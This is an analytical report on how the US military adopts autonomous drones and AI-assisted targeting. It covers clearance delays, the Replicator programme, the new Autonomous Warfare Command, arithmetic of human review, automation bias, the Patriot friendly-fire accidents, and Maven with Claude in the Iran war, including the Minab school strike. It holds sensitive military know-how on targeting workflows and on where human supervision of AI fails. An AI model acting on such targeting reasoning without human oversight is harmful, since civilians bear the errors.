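Steckler reports that pilots recall waiting about five minutes for clearance to attack in Iraq in the early 2000s and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s. These figures rely on the pilots' memories, and the two wars differed in many ways. But stricter rules of engagement are a likelier cause of so large a difference than aircraft or radios, which had if anything improved.

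A long wait for clearance reduces the value of a faster weapon, so an army that keeps clearance at a high level has little reason to pay for speed elsewhere. Suppose it takes ten minutes to find a target and attack it, not counting clearance, and an autonomous drone cuts this to five. If clearance takes five minutes, the total falls from 15 minutes to 10, a saving of a third. If clearance takes an hour, the total falls from 70 minutes to 65, a saving of about 7%.

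An army could also respond to the same wait by approving attacks in advance. If most targets have driven off by the time clearance arrives, a commander may prefer to authorise a type of target, an area and a period, and let the drones select and attack targets within those limits. This would remove the delay and still satisfy the rule that a commander approves the use of force. Steckler gives no evidence that American commanders do this with autonomous drones. He says rules of engagement for such systems don't exist yet, and asks whether a machine could ever act in "self-defence", the one case in which crews can attack without waiting for clearance.

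### The captain who said no

In 2024, during the US Navy's fighting against the Houthi movement in Yemen, the captain of a warship delayed installing an AI software update. A defence official who works on AI told Steckler that the captain was unsure about using the system in combat. Steckler attributes the delay to inadequate doctrine and training, which had not given the captain enough reason to trust the software.

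The captain's choice seems sensible, since people were firing missiles at ships in the area, the existing software was familiar, and the captain would have had to answer for any failure. But the case fits poorly with the theories of hierarchy, because the delay came from a subordinate's discretion. Mission command may make it easier to delegate to a machine, but it also lets officers on the spot refuse to use one. A more centralised navy would have ordered the captain to install the update, and the ship would have adopted it sooner, whether or not that was wise.

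It is a single story from one unnamed official, and Steckler doesn't identify the software or what it did.

### Replicator

The Pentagon's best-known attempt to field drones quickly was Replicator, which the Biden administration launched in August 2023. The administration promised autonomous systems "at a scale of multiple thousands" within 18 to 24 months, but by the deadline in August 2025 the programme had delivered only hundreds. Most were Switchblades, loitering munitions that cost roughly $100,000 each, while most expendable drones in Ukraine cost less than $1,000.

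Two officials who worked on Replicator told Steckler what went wrong. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defence, had decided to use money the military services already had, hoping to avoid new bureaucracy. Because the services held the money, they could insist on their existing contracts. A committee drawn from the services chose the drones, and some of its officers may have lacked the technical knowledge to choose well. Two offices then split responsibility for the Switchblade, one managing the aircraft and the other the munition it carried.

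Replicator had a sponsor near the top of the Pentagon who couldn't direct the people doing the buying. Those officials blamed divided authority, not too much central control. But they had an interest in blaming the process, and there were other problems. American factories could not make cheap drones in large numbers. Early tests had not prepared the Switchblade for the jamming it met in Ukraine. Units received the new systems without guidance on how to use them.

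LUCAS, the American copy of the Shahed, is a useful comparison because the Pentagon bought it too. SpektreWorks, which may have had as few as 15 employees, won a $30 million contract in the summer of 2025, and its drones were flying in combat less than a year later. The company was copying an existing design, and LUCAS needed no new software for choosing targets. Even so, the case shows that the American hierarchy can move quickly when the technology is ready and the purchase is simple.

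### How much of the delay comes from command?

Several of the largest obstacles would remain even if every commander approved of autonomous weapons. Small drones still can't carry enough computing power to judge a confusing scene. Steckler quotes one drone manufacturer as saying that building drones in the United States is "literally 100 times more expensive", because the country limits the use of Chinese parts in weapons. A worker at one Ukrainian manufacturer earns about $500 a month, roughly a tenth of the American wage.

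American defence spending reached about $1 trillion in 2026, but getting money to new projects is difficult. When retired Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, the first head of the Pentagon's AI centre, asked a congressional subcommittee for funds to experiment, its members demanded a line-by-line account of how he would use them. He said he felt he had been "punched in the face for 30 minutes". Congress was behaving like any superior that does not fully trust its agent. Its caution protects taxpayers, but officials cannot itemise spending on an experiment before they know its results.

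Command and supervision delay adoption through the need for clearance to fire, the habit of punishing failure, and commanders' reluctance to use weapons they do not trust. These delays mostly affect weapons that already exist. For autonomous weapons that would search behind the general's ridge, immature software is probably the tighter limit at present, and the chain of command will matter more once the software works. This judgement rests on scattered cases, because nobody has published figures that divide the delay among its causes.

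### Autonomous Warfare Command

The Pentagon's current answer to these problems is a new headquarters, and its first plan for one was modest. In April 2026 Hegseth told the House Armed Services Committee that he would soon announce a "sub-unified command" for autonomous warfare. MeriTalk's *Hegseth Signals New Autonomous Warfare Sub-Unified Command* describes this as a joint headquarters that a senior commander can create inside a larger command with the defence secretary's approval. DefenseScoop reports that Southern Command had begun setting up its own autonomous warfare command a week before Hegseth spoke to the committee.

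In June the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed something bigger, a combatant command under a four-star general. Combatant commands direct American forces in a region, such as the Middle East, or for a function, such as cyber operations. The committee's bill would allow the command but not require it. Staff told reporters that the committee had also considered creating a new military service or leaving the work to existing organisations, according to *Lawmakers Eye Four-Star Command for Unmanned, Autonomous Systems* in Air & Space Forces Magazine.

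On 30 September Hegseth announced Autonomous Warfare Command, which is to have "service-like authorities", according to Vincent (2026) in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*. Normally the Army, Navy and other services recruit, train and equip forces, and the combatant commands use them. Special Operations Command is the main exception, because Congress gave it its own budget and the power to buy special equipment. The new command would get something similar for drones and other robots. Hegseth also ordered new career fields for specialists in autonomous systems. Myers and Tucker (2026), in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*, report that each service will set up a component of the command.

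A temporary team called Project Agincourt is preparing the ground. Its leaders are Owen West, who took leave from running the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, and Max Strasiser, a senior enlisted Navy SEAL. They report directly to Hegseth. A memo they issued on 30 November gives these dates:

- 4 December 2026: send guidance to the armed forces and direct the services on careers in robotics
- 31 December 2026: consult Congress on the powers to buy equipment and act like a service
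- 7 January 2027: nominate the first permanent commander
- 1 October 2027: reach initial operational capability, meaning the command can begin its work

Congress must authorise a new combatant command by law, Vincent reports, and no such law was in force by early December. If Congress does not act, according to the memo, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". Hegseth could assemble a weaker version from powers he already holds, but he can't give the command money that Congress has not approved. The Pentagon asked for close to $74 billion for drones and defences against them in 2027. According to Inside Government Contracts' *The Pentagon’s New Sub-Unified Command for Autonomous Warfare* (2026), nearly all of the new money for its existing autonomous warfare group depended on a separate budget bill that might not pass. Hegseth's relations with Congress may make approval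 harder to get. In October 2025 he ordered Pentagon staff to route all communication with Congress through one office, which Steckler takes as a sign of broken trust.

### One headquarters or many?

The case for the command rests largely on one explanation of why Replicator failed. In DefenseScoop's *Senate pushes DOD to create new combatant command for unmanned systems* (2026), a Senate staffer said that Replicator bought equipment without a coherent way to turn it into trained units and deliver them to commanders. The Senate's version of the command could run its own tests and buy drones directly from commercial marketplaces. Another staffer expected it to hand the job of producing drone forces back to the services later. Witness testimony in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Marks Opening Statement* used the example of Russia's drone force to argue more broadly that the advantage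 comes from organising the technology as well as owning it.

A single headquarters would also create new career fields in which officers need autonomous systems to succeed if they are to be promoted, just as helicopter pilots needed helicopters. This would partly correct the incentives that favour older weapons. But these officers could also be unwilling to report that a favoured system has failed, repeating the mistake of the Apache–Shadow programme. The risk is greater if the command also tests the systems it buys.

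Most critics object to the extra bureaucracy. In Responsible Statecraft's *Critics slam idea to create US combatant command for robots*, Justin Logan of the Cato Institute notes that Hegseth wants to cut the number of four-star generals by 20 per cent, and predicts that the command would act as "a sales team" for robotics. Dan Grazier of the Stimson Center thinks people with a stake in the command would make it hard to close, which casts doubt on the plan to hand its work back to the services. Autonomy Global's *A Drone Combatant Command* argues that drones are tools, not a region or domain of war, so the Pentagon needs clearer policy and authority instead of a new command.

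Brandon Carr of the Quincy Institute, which publishes Responsible Statecraft, has a more specific objection. Many future robots will be part of a soldier's personal equipment, and he thinks the services should integrate them at the lowest levels. Deptula, the retired Air Force general, fears that a central command would make drones less responsive to the commanders who need them most. (Weapons contractors help to fund the Mitchell Institute, where he works.)

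These objections are strongest if the headquarters keeps control of the drones in battle. They are weaker if it buys and trains centrally, then gives the drones to others to use. Hegseth says Project Agincourt will move decisions and money closer to frontline units, which suggests the headquarters will hand the drones over. Senator Roger Wicker, who chairs the Senate committee, wants the command to "standardize" how all the services use uncrewed systems in combat, which sounds closer to keeping control.

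Central authority over buying does not by itself keep a programme on time or on budget. Steckler notes that the F-35 fighter has had a single joint office since 2001 and still suffered more than a decade of delays and $250 billion in extra costs. The comparison is harsh because a cheap drone is much simpler than a stealth fighter, but an autonomous drone's software is still complex.

The command's mission statement, as Vincent quotes it, covers building and sustaining uncrewed forces and adapting them quickly, but not who would approve their attacks. If regional commanders keep engagement authority and the rules of engagement stay the same, a drone that enters service years sooner could still wait an hour over its target for clearance.

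## Can people supervise strikes at machine speed?

A crew that waits an hour for clearance may lose its target, but officers can also give clearance too easily. Software now proposes targets far faster than a planning staff used to, and an officer who has to approve hundreds a day may stop checking them properly. Whether people can keep up depends partly on how many officers are on duty.

### The arithmetic of review

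The number of reviewers an army needs at any moment is the number of targets proposed per hour multiplied by the hours each review takes. Suppose software proposes 5,000 targets a day, or about 208 an hour. If each review takes one minute, the army needs about 3.5 reviewers working at any moment. If each takes ten minutes, it needs about 35, and if each takes an hour, about 208.

These figures are for targets that arrive evenly around the clock, with one person checking each target once and nobody taking a break. With eight-hour shifts, the army needs three times as many people, or about 625 for the hour-long reviews. That is fewer than the staff of four Predator patrols in 2011, so a large air force could do this if it had enough people with the right training.

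Waiting adds to the time. Take one reviewer who averages two minutes a case and can therefore finish 30 an hour. If 20 cases an hour arrive at random, each takes six minutes on average from arrival to decision. If 27 arrive, each takes 20 minutes, although the reviewer still spends only two minutes on it. The formula is:

mean time = 1 / (service rate − arrival rate)

With 20 arrivals an hour, the formula gives an average of 1/(30 − 20) hours, or six minutes. With 27 it gives 20 minutes, and with 30 or more the queue keeps growing. The formula assumes that cases arrive independently, that the reviewer takes them in order, and that most reviews are short while a few are very long. If every review took exactly two minutes, the averages would be four and eleven minutes. Real targets probably arrive in clusters, as when several rocket launchers come out of hiding together, which makes the waits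 longer.

A little spare capacity therefore helps a great deal. At 208 targets an hour and two minutes each, seven reviewers sharing a queue can barely keep up, and the average time per target, including waiting, eventually climbs to about 37 minutes. With an eighth reviewer, it is about three minutes. Commanders with only seven reviewers will be tempted to shorten the reviews to clear the backlog.

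A short review can still be useful. In one minute, an officer can confirm that the coordinates match the building in the picture, but finding out who uses the building takes longer. The officers who worked with Lavender reportedly had about 20 seconds for each name.

### The Patriot accidents

People can also supervise a machine badly when they have little to do. During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado, killing its two crew members. According to SpaceNews, a Patriot battery locked on to an American F-16 two days later, and the following week a Patriot missile hit a US Navy jet, killing the pilot.

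The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. FlightGlobal reported that vital parts of the battery's communications equipment were still in transit, so the battery had to work in "autonomous mode". Here the phrase means it was cut off from other units, which could have told it what was in the sky. Its computer classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars. The newly trained crew believed they were under attack and fired. US Central Command found that they had followed the existing procedures and rules of engagement, which suggests that the procedures were part of the problem.

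The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the defence secretary, investigated the accidents and still called the Patriot a "substantial success" against missiles. According to MIT Technology Review, the board's criticisms were that the United States had deployed too many batteries, that these ran largely automatically, and that the Army had trained their operators to trust the system. An Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reported that the officers in charge of firing had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had "atrophied".

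The U.S. Army Research Laboratory put friendly fire at 18 per cent of Patriot engagements in the war. That fits two friendly aircraft shot down in about 11 engagements, since the Patriots also shot down eight or nine Iraqi missiles. A crew had a few seconds to judge a rare event, and much of what it knew came from the computer it was supposed to check. The number of engagements cannot explain the accidents, because the United States and its allies had 62 batteries in the region and most crews never fired.

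More reviewers looking at the same wrong label on the same screen would not have helped, but a working link to another radar might have. Even in the mode that requires an operator to approve each launch, the approval adds little if the operator has no independent reason to doubt the classification. *Patriot Wars* (CNAS, 2017) blames a complex mix of human and machine failures. John Hawley, the Army psychologist who wrote it and first worked on the Patriot in the late 1970s, says the human side of automation is often the hardest part to fix.

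### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested it on about 9,000 adults in nine countries for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). Participants had to identify aircraft, some with advice from an AI system or a human analyst. Horowitz and Kahn varied how competent the adviser was said to be.

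People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among people who knew a lot. The difficulty of the task and the description of the adviser also mattered. If soldiers behave the same way, a short introductory course on AI could make them worse supervisors than no course at all.

The participants were members of the public and nobody's life depended on their answers, so the result may not apply to a targeting cell. There is less evidence about officers, and most of it concerns their attitudes. Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer, surveyed officers at American war colleges and found that they may support adopting AI weapons without trusting them. A survey cannot establish what the same officers would do when they are tired and have 30 cases waiting.

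Analysts do not always defer to software. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, an interview with Hendrix (2026), the reporter Katrina Manson describes an early example from Project Maven, the Pentagon's effort to bring AI into targeting. Maven's first algorithms went to a base in Somalia to find objects in drone video. They marked almost everything, and the marks flickered on and off because the algorithms analysed each frame separately. The analysts found this distracting and soon stopped using the algorithms. Some of the doubters changed their minds after an improved version spotted a person hiding in bushes whom no analyst had noticed.

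A good program may be harder to supervise than a bad one, because its mistakes are rare. Suppose 1 in 50 of the 5,000 daily targets is wrong, or 100 a day. A reviewer who checks 480 targets in a shift will see about ten of these errors. If reviewers catch half, 50 wrong targets get through each day. Now suppose the program improves until only 1 in 500 targets is wrong. The reviewer sees about one error per shift and may stop expecting any. Even if reviewers then caught nothing, only ten wrong targets a day would get through, so the better program would still be safer at the same volume. The danger is that a commander who trusts it will ask for more targets, or use it on kinds of targets whose error rate nobody has measured.

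### Maven over Iran

The United States used the Maven Smart System on a far larger scale in the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how it works. Palantir's software combines drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and documents on one map. In 2024 Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources. Computer vision draws yellow boxes around possible targets. When an operator picks one, the program ranks the aircraft and other weapons that could attack it, using measures such as distance, fuel and time to strike. The operator can then order the strike and watch the result on the same screen. Before Maven, staff moved information by hand between eight or nine systems.

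Maven later included Anthropic's language model, Claude. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that users could ask for target lists by type, such as radar stations or senior commanders, and rank them by importance. After an attack, the system could go through the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

Steckler cites figures from an official of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses imagery for the Pentagon. The targeting process handled fewer than 100 targets a day before computer vision, 1,000 with it, and 5,000 once Claude was added. CSIS gives the same multiples, citing an unnamed agency official in Manson's book, so the figures may rest on one person's account. They measure how many targets the system can process, not how many the military attacks.

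American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in the first 38 days, or about 342 a day. At 5,000 a day, Maven could have processed all 13,000 in less than three days. By July Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, had reportedly told the Pentagon and the White House that the target list was mostly exhausted (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). Manson cautioned that striking 1,000 targets in a day "doesn't have to be because of AI". Many of the targets were probably on file long before the war.

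At 342 strikes a day, a one-hour review of every target would have kept about 14 people busy at any given time. The first day's strikes would have required about 42. Central Command also had to review targets that it then rejected. Nobody has published how many there were, but a headquarters of its size could surely have found a few dozen more reviewers. Any rush was therefore largely a choice about pace and staffing, at least for buildings and other fixed targets. A mobile launcher might escape during an hour's review, however many reviewers are available.

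No published figure shows how long officers spent on each target. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that the time for review was "exceedingly small" and that mistakes would follow. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses at a September hearing warned Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control. CSIS is more optimistic and writes that Maven can speed up decisions without sacrificing analytical rigour. Its strongest evidence is the exercise in which 20 people matched the performance of a 2003 cell of 2,000, but the passage it quotes about that exercise gives no error rate.

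If software does the work of 1,980 people, an army could improve review by assigning 100 of them to look for mistakes, and still have 1,880 free for other work.

Speed is also less risky in some jobs than in others. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by the Air Force officer Patricia Brennan, reports that AI cut the time needed to get threat intelligence to cockpits from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. A false warning may send a pilot on an unnecessary detour, which is much less harmful than striking a false target, so it makes sense to send warnings without waiting for an analyst.

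### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, an American strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. A UN mission counted 157 dead, and Iranian state media reported 182.

According to Just Security, the school shared a block with buildings used by the navy of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, and those buildings were a lawful target. The school had once been part of the base. According to a preliminary Central Command assessment that Klare describes, American intelligence maps did not show that it had long since become a school.

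A letter to the defence secretary from the Office of Senator Tim Kaine (2026) cites reports that an analyst questioned the building's military label as early as 2019. The department nevertheless kept revalidating it as a target. Three people told CNN that staff ignored repeated warnings in the Pentagon's target-development software to recheck old intelligence, for reasons of "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*.

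Accounts differ on AI's role. In March officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error and called it "human error in wartime". Bloomberg later reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Both accounts can be true, since people could have left a wrong entry in a database for years and the software could then have put it on a list that people approved too quickly. In that case the original mistake was human, but the pace of the campaign made people less likely to catch it.

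Rechecking might not have taken long. Suppose a tenth of the first day's 1,000 targets carried a warning about old intelligence, and an analyst needed half an hour to check each one. That is 50 hours, or about six analysts for one shift. An analyst with fresh imagery and the 2019 objection would probably have caught this mistake. With only the approved label and a picture of a building, the extra half-hour might not have helped, as with the Patriot crews.

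The military has replied publicly that people make the decisions. "AI is not making lethal decisions," Hegseth told the Senate Armed Services Committee, as CNN reported. Retired general David Petraeus also believes that a person made the final decision at Minab. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike, The Next Web reported. These statements may all be accurate, but they don't establish what the person who approved the target saw, how long that person had to decide, or whether anyone had passed on the analyst's doubts.

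The Pentagon's investigation should answer these questions, but it remains secret. An American official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school had been hit. After two initial phases of review, the Pentagon gave the inquiry to a general from outside Central Command. According to Egypt Independent, members of Congress say that the general submitted a first version in April and that Central Command has held on to it since. An official told CNN that the inquiry was delayed because it had to look further into failures that went back years and involved several layers of the system.

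Lawmakers demanded the Pentagon's findings on the Iran school strike on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Kaine asked for answers to his own questions by 14 August. The Pentagon had not released the findings by 26 November. Meanwhile, the UN mission said there were grounds to believe the strike was a war crime.

Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often comes from "false assumptions that go unchallenged". He said AI can speed up that kind of error if it only copies what staff already do. Minab fits his description well, and so does the 2021 strike in Kabul, which involved no comparable software.

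### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

The targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April is still secret. Bloomberg first reported on it in June, and the latest public edition dates from 2018.

The main change in the new doctrine, according to Amoussou's summary of Bloomberg's report, is that it foresees systems in which AI could begin some steps while a person supervises. Under the existing procedure, a human operator begins each action. A representative of the Joint Chiefs of Staff told Bloomberg that the revision took several years and draws on lessons from past operations. A defence official added that the department's AI tools do not select and strike targets autonomously, and that military leaders still control every engagement.

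How much the change matters depends on which steps AI may begin. If it detects a truck and orders a satellite picture without asking, few people would object. It might also estimate the harm to civilians and draft a plan of attack, which would save time but give an officer a finished proposal that is easier to accept than to question. If it begins the attack itself and a person can only stop it, the system is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon under Directive 3000.09 and would normally need senior review. *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, an article by the software company SoftwareSeni, interprets the doctrine in this last way, with commanders monitoring strikes that AI has begun. That interpretation goes further than Amoussou's summary and is hard to reconcile with the official's statement.

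If an officer must approve each attack, a target that nobody has reviewed stays on the list. Under a veto system, the attack goes ahead unless an officer objects, so attacks can start without review when reviewers fall behind. Suppose a reviewer averages two minutes a case and each attack starts five minutes after the software proposes it. With 20 cases an hour, about 43 per cent of the attacks would start before the reviewer had finished with them. With 27 an hour, the share would rise to about 78 per cent, even though the reviewer was just as careful and a human still supervised every attack on paper.

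American law holds commanders responsible for their decisions but places no explicit limits on where in the kill chain AI can operate, CNN reports. However, DiNapoli (2026) notes in *The End of the Loop* that White House policy forbids agencies to use AI to remove the human "in the loop" from actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

### Approving each target or setting limits in advance

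*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that supervision by a person "on the loop" fails in realistic conditions because automation bias and short decision times turn it into rubber-stamping. The Patriot accidents support this for cases where the supervisor has only seconds to decide and no independent information. But a person can also supervise a weapon before it attacks, by limiting where, when and against what it may be used. Officers on warships already do this when they decide whether to put a Phalanx gun in automatic mode.

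The main attraction of setting limits in advance, instead of approving each strike, is that the commander's work no longer grows with the number of targets. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, describes a commander who has 90 seconds to judge AI recommendations from a system they didn't build and can't fully audit. The same commander could instead spend an afternoon deciding whether drones may attack rocket launchers in one valley between two and three in the morning, with time to consult a lawyer, read the test results and ask who lives there.

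Suppose 30 lorries an hour drive through that valley and the software mistakes one lorry in 500 for a launcher. In one hour, the chance of at least one wrong attack is about 6 per cent. If the commander leaves the permission open for 12 hours, the chance rises to about 51 per cent. If the commander keeps the 12 hours but halves the area, and so the number of lorries, it is about 30 per cent. These figures assume that traffic is steady and that each mistake is independent of the others. The mistakes would not be independent if the software confused launchers with one particular model of lorry, and a convoy of that model could then lead to several wrong attacks.

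Setting limits in advance has a serious drawback, because the decision relies on what the commander knew at the time. Families fleeing another town might enter the area afterwards. An officer approving each target could see them on the video, if there was time to look. Advance limits therefore suit short periods, places where few civilians are likely to turn up, and targets that are hard to mistake for anything else.

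Limits on time, area and target type would not have saved the school in Minab. A commander could have limited the attack to one night, one block and one type of target, such as buildings in a naval base, and the error in the database would still have put the school inside those limits. The school was a civilian building because of how people used it, which a weapon cannot reliably recognise from the shape of a roof. Somebody has to examine each target whose status depends on its use.

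An army could combine the two methods and review some targets for longer than others. If 4,500 of the 5,000 daily targets are isolated radars and launchers that need a minute each, and 500 are buildings that need an hour, the work occupies about 24 people at any moment, compared with 208 if every target got an hour. The weak point is the sorting, because if the software does it from the same old records, it will assign a school labelled as a barracks to the one-minute review.

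Limits can also apply to the evidence for a strike. The warnings about old intelligence before Minab were alerts that staff could ignore. The software could instead block a target until someone had added recent imagery and answered any recorded objection. Commanders would sometimes lose a legitimate target while they waited. A similar rule could stop a drone unit after ten attacks until an analyst had looked at what it hit, so that the unit would not repeat a systematic mistake with all its drones.

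Lewis thinks this last kind of check matters more than whether a person or a machine makes the decision, because an army that never assesses results cannot tell whether its tools are making things better or worse. He also told O'Connor that armed forces rarely ask for features in their AI tools to prevent civilian harm, so suppliers do not build them.

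## Does war remove these constraints, and do other armies share them?

The United States, which requires these tests, vetoes and clearances, has fought its recent wars far from home, with no risk of conquest. A country fighting for survival might drop such constraints, and an army with a different tradition of command might never have had them. Ukraine, which has faced a full-scale Russian invasion since February 2022, offers the best evidence of how war affects them.

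### Ten days to approve a drone

Steckler reports that before 2022 Ukraine took one to two years on average to test and approve an unmanned system, and that it has since cut this to as little as two weeks. Under the old procedure, officials studied the technical paperwork, ran tests and researched whether the armed forces needed the product. In 2023 the defence ministry called the procedure "unreasonably long" and unacceptable in wartime, according to Ukrinform's *Gov't endorses motion to speed up delivery of drones, e-warfare capabilities*.

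The ministry then set itself a deadline of 20 days, which it cut to ten in May 2024. *Only five documents*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, lists what a manufacturer has to submit: a description of the weapon, a test programme, a test report confirming each claimed characteristic, draft technical specifications and the design documents. A commission examines them and recommends the weapon for use. According to the ministry's *Codification of new models of unmanned aerial systems (UAS)*, the ten-day deadline applies only if the papers are complete, so the tests take extra time. Manufacturers run these tests themselves unless they ask to use a military range. Testing has therefore continued during the war, but the companies that want to sell the drones now do most of it.

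A later reform, announced while Mykhailo Fedorov was defence minister, went further by letting officials approve a drone that nobody in the armed forces has asked for. Under the rules in the ministry's *Ministry of Defence streamlines weapons codification*, a manufacturer approves its own specifications and needs only its own quality certificate to make a sale, with no extra state oversight. Fedorov said that Ukraine had seven drone makers when the invasion began and now has more than 500.

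UNN's *Government simplified the procedure for purchasing drones and EW for the front* reports that military units can also buy drones and parts directly. Asters, a Ukrainian law firm, describes a separate scheme in which the ministry buys new products for "experimental combat use" and completes the approval afterwards, so testing takes place at the front.

Operators of small drones no longer need a medical examination, and their unit commander can authorise them with a written order. They also no longer have to put their contact details on the drone, a requirement the ministry considered a safety risk. These exemptions last until three months after martial law ends, according to *Ministry of Defence simplifies regulations for using UAVs*.

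Ukraine formally established its Unmanned Systems Forces on 25 June 2024, the first military branch of its kind, according to Inside Unmanned Systems. The Pentagon announced an Autonomous Warfare Command more than two years later.

### What the war did not change

Even Russia's invasion did not immediately end cultural resistance among Ukraine's most senior leaders. The analyst Olena Kryzhanivska told Steckler that they at first resisted cheap first-person-view drones, and later fibre-optic ones, because the drones seemed low-tech. Russia gained an early advantage before demand from the front overcame the Ukrainian leaders' doubts.

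The technical limits have lasted longer. Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025 and was still recruiting. Soldiers say a pilot needs about three months to become minimally effective, so better autonomy would greatly reduce training. Steckler says Ukraine still needs pilots because people outperform the autonomous systems available. Oleksandr Syrskyi, Ukraine's commander-in-chief, said in August 2025 that AI was in use almost everywhere but could make mistakes.

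Ukrainian units can choose from hundreds of manufacturers with little paperwork, and they have mostly chosen piloted drones. This is good evidence that slow purchasing is not the main obstacle to full autonomy, but it is not conclusive. The government officially says it does not field fully autonomous weapons, which may discourage companies from offering them.

Fast buying also created a need for new controls. After Ukraine's anti-corruption agency, the NACP, studied corruption risks, the ministry ordered that battlefield data determine which drones it needs. According to the law firm Proelium Law, soldiers must upload their drones' video to a military system called Delta to verify each kill, and the most effective units receive more equipment. This probably favours piloted drones, because a drone without a radio link cannot send back video.

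### Soldiers as testers

A Ukrainian soldier told Steckler that his unit did not worry about equipment failing at the front: "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it." This works well for cheap drones with obvious faults. If a drone's video fails on three flights in ten, a unit that flies it 20 times will almost certainly notice.

Rare targeting errors are much harder to find this way. If the software attacks the wrong object once in 100 flights, there is only an 18 per cent chance that 20 flights will include at least one such attack. The people most at risk, such as a farmer on a tractor, also have no say in whether the unit keeps the drone.

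### Did the legal checks change?

Additional Protocol I (1977) has bound Ukraine since July 1990, and martial law does not suspend it. Article 36 requires states to review a new weapon during its "study, development, acquisition or adoption" (ICRC, *Article 36 of Additional Protocol I*). The five documents that manufacturers submit do not include a legal opinion, so any review must happen at another stage.

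Ukraine has not renounced this duty. Two defence ministry lawyers write in Articles of War's *Ukraine’s New Voluntary Report on the Implementation of IHL* (2025) that the ministry published a voluntary report in late 2024 on how it applies the law of war, including a chapter on the legal review of new weapons. The report itself (Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, 2024) also describes a government advisory commission on the law of war. The ministry's legal department leads the commission's working group on weapons and methods of fighting.

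A few lawyers could review each broad type of drone, but they would struggle to review every change made by 500 manufacturers and the units that modify their drones. In April 2026 the Red Cross committee brought lawyers, soldiers and engineers together in Kyiv to discuss this problem, according to *Legal Review of Weapons in the Context of Decentralized Development*, a notice from Harvard Law School's PILAC programme.

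The rules on attacks also still apply. In *Autonomous Lethal Drones*, Sari, a law professor at the University of Exeter, analyses the test near Bakhmut in which Ukrainian quadcopters reportedly killed Russian soldiers. He doubts parts of the story, finding it odd that anyone would test a weapon without collecting performance data, or use live warheads when harmless ones could have demonstrated the software.

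If the story is true, the operators could have dealt with one legal problem by making sure before launch that there were no civilians in the area. The drones would then not have needed to distinguish soldiers from civilians. But the operators had not verified the particular people whom the drones attacked, so the drones still had to recognise a soldier too badly wounded to fight, whom the law protects.

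The drones also had to recognise surrender and avoid excessive damage to civilian property. If they could not recognise surrender, Sari argues, using them might have amounted to fighting on the basis that there would be no survivors, which the law forbids even if no Russian soldier tried to surrender. The published account does not establish whether the drones could meet any of these requirements.

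### Would a major war do the same for the United States?

Steckler expects a total war with an equal, such as China, to lower most but not all of the American barriers. Congress would stop arguing over individual budget lines. The bureaucracy would speed up, as it did when the government created the War Production Board within weeks of Pearl Harbor. Officers attached to older weapons would hold out until losses changed their minds, and tests would be shorter. But American factories could not quickly replace the Chinese parts they rely on, and some of the hardest software problems might remain unsolved no matter how much was spent.

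A smaller war does much less to remove these constraints. Units in Iraq and Afghanistan urgently requested vehicles that could withstand roadside bombs but waited years for them, and hundreds of American troops died because of the delays, according to Steckler.

The counter-argument is that haste produces weapons soldiers will not trust. The US rushed the M-16 rifle to Vietnam, where it often failed. It also rushed the B-29 bomber into production during the Second World War, and lost more B-29s to engine trouble than to enemy fire. Many soldiers in Ukraine came to criticise American drones that performed badly early in the war. Two former directors of the Pentagon's test office warn that cutting its staff could give troops "shiny new tools that fail when it matters most".

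Most of these examples come from Steckler, who warns that unready equipment either goes unused or puts soldiers' lives and missions at greater risk. He predicts that no commander would field equipment that put friendly forces at unacceptable risk, but the M-16 and the B-29 are reasons to doubt this.

The outcome probably depends on whether soldiers can refuse the weapon. A Ukrainian unit can throw away a $500 drone and buy a different one, so a bad design soon disappears. A marine in Vietnam could not choose another rifle. If the Pentagon ordered huge numbers of one model of autonomous drone, American troops would be closer to the marine's position, and a faulty drone would be even more dangerous to them than a faulty rifle if it might mistake them for the enemy.

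### Russia

Russia's official position in UN talks is that the existing law of war covers autonomous weapons. It appears to have gone further than Ukraine in fielding drones that search for their own targets, such as the V2U. Russia created a drone force on 12 November 2025, more than 16 months after Ukraine did.

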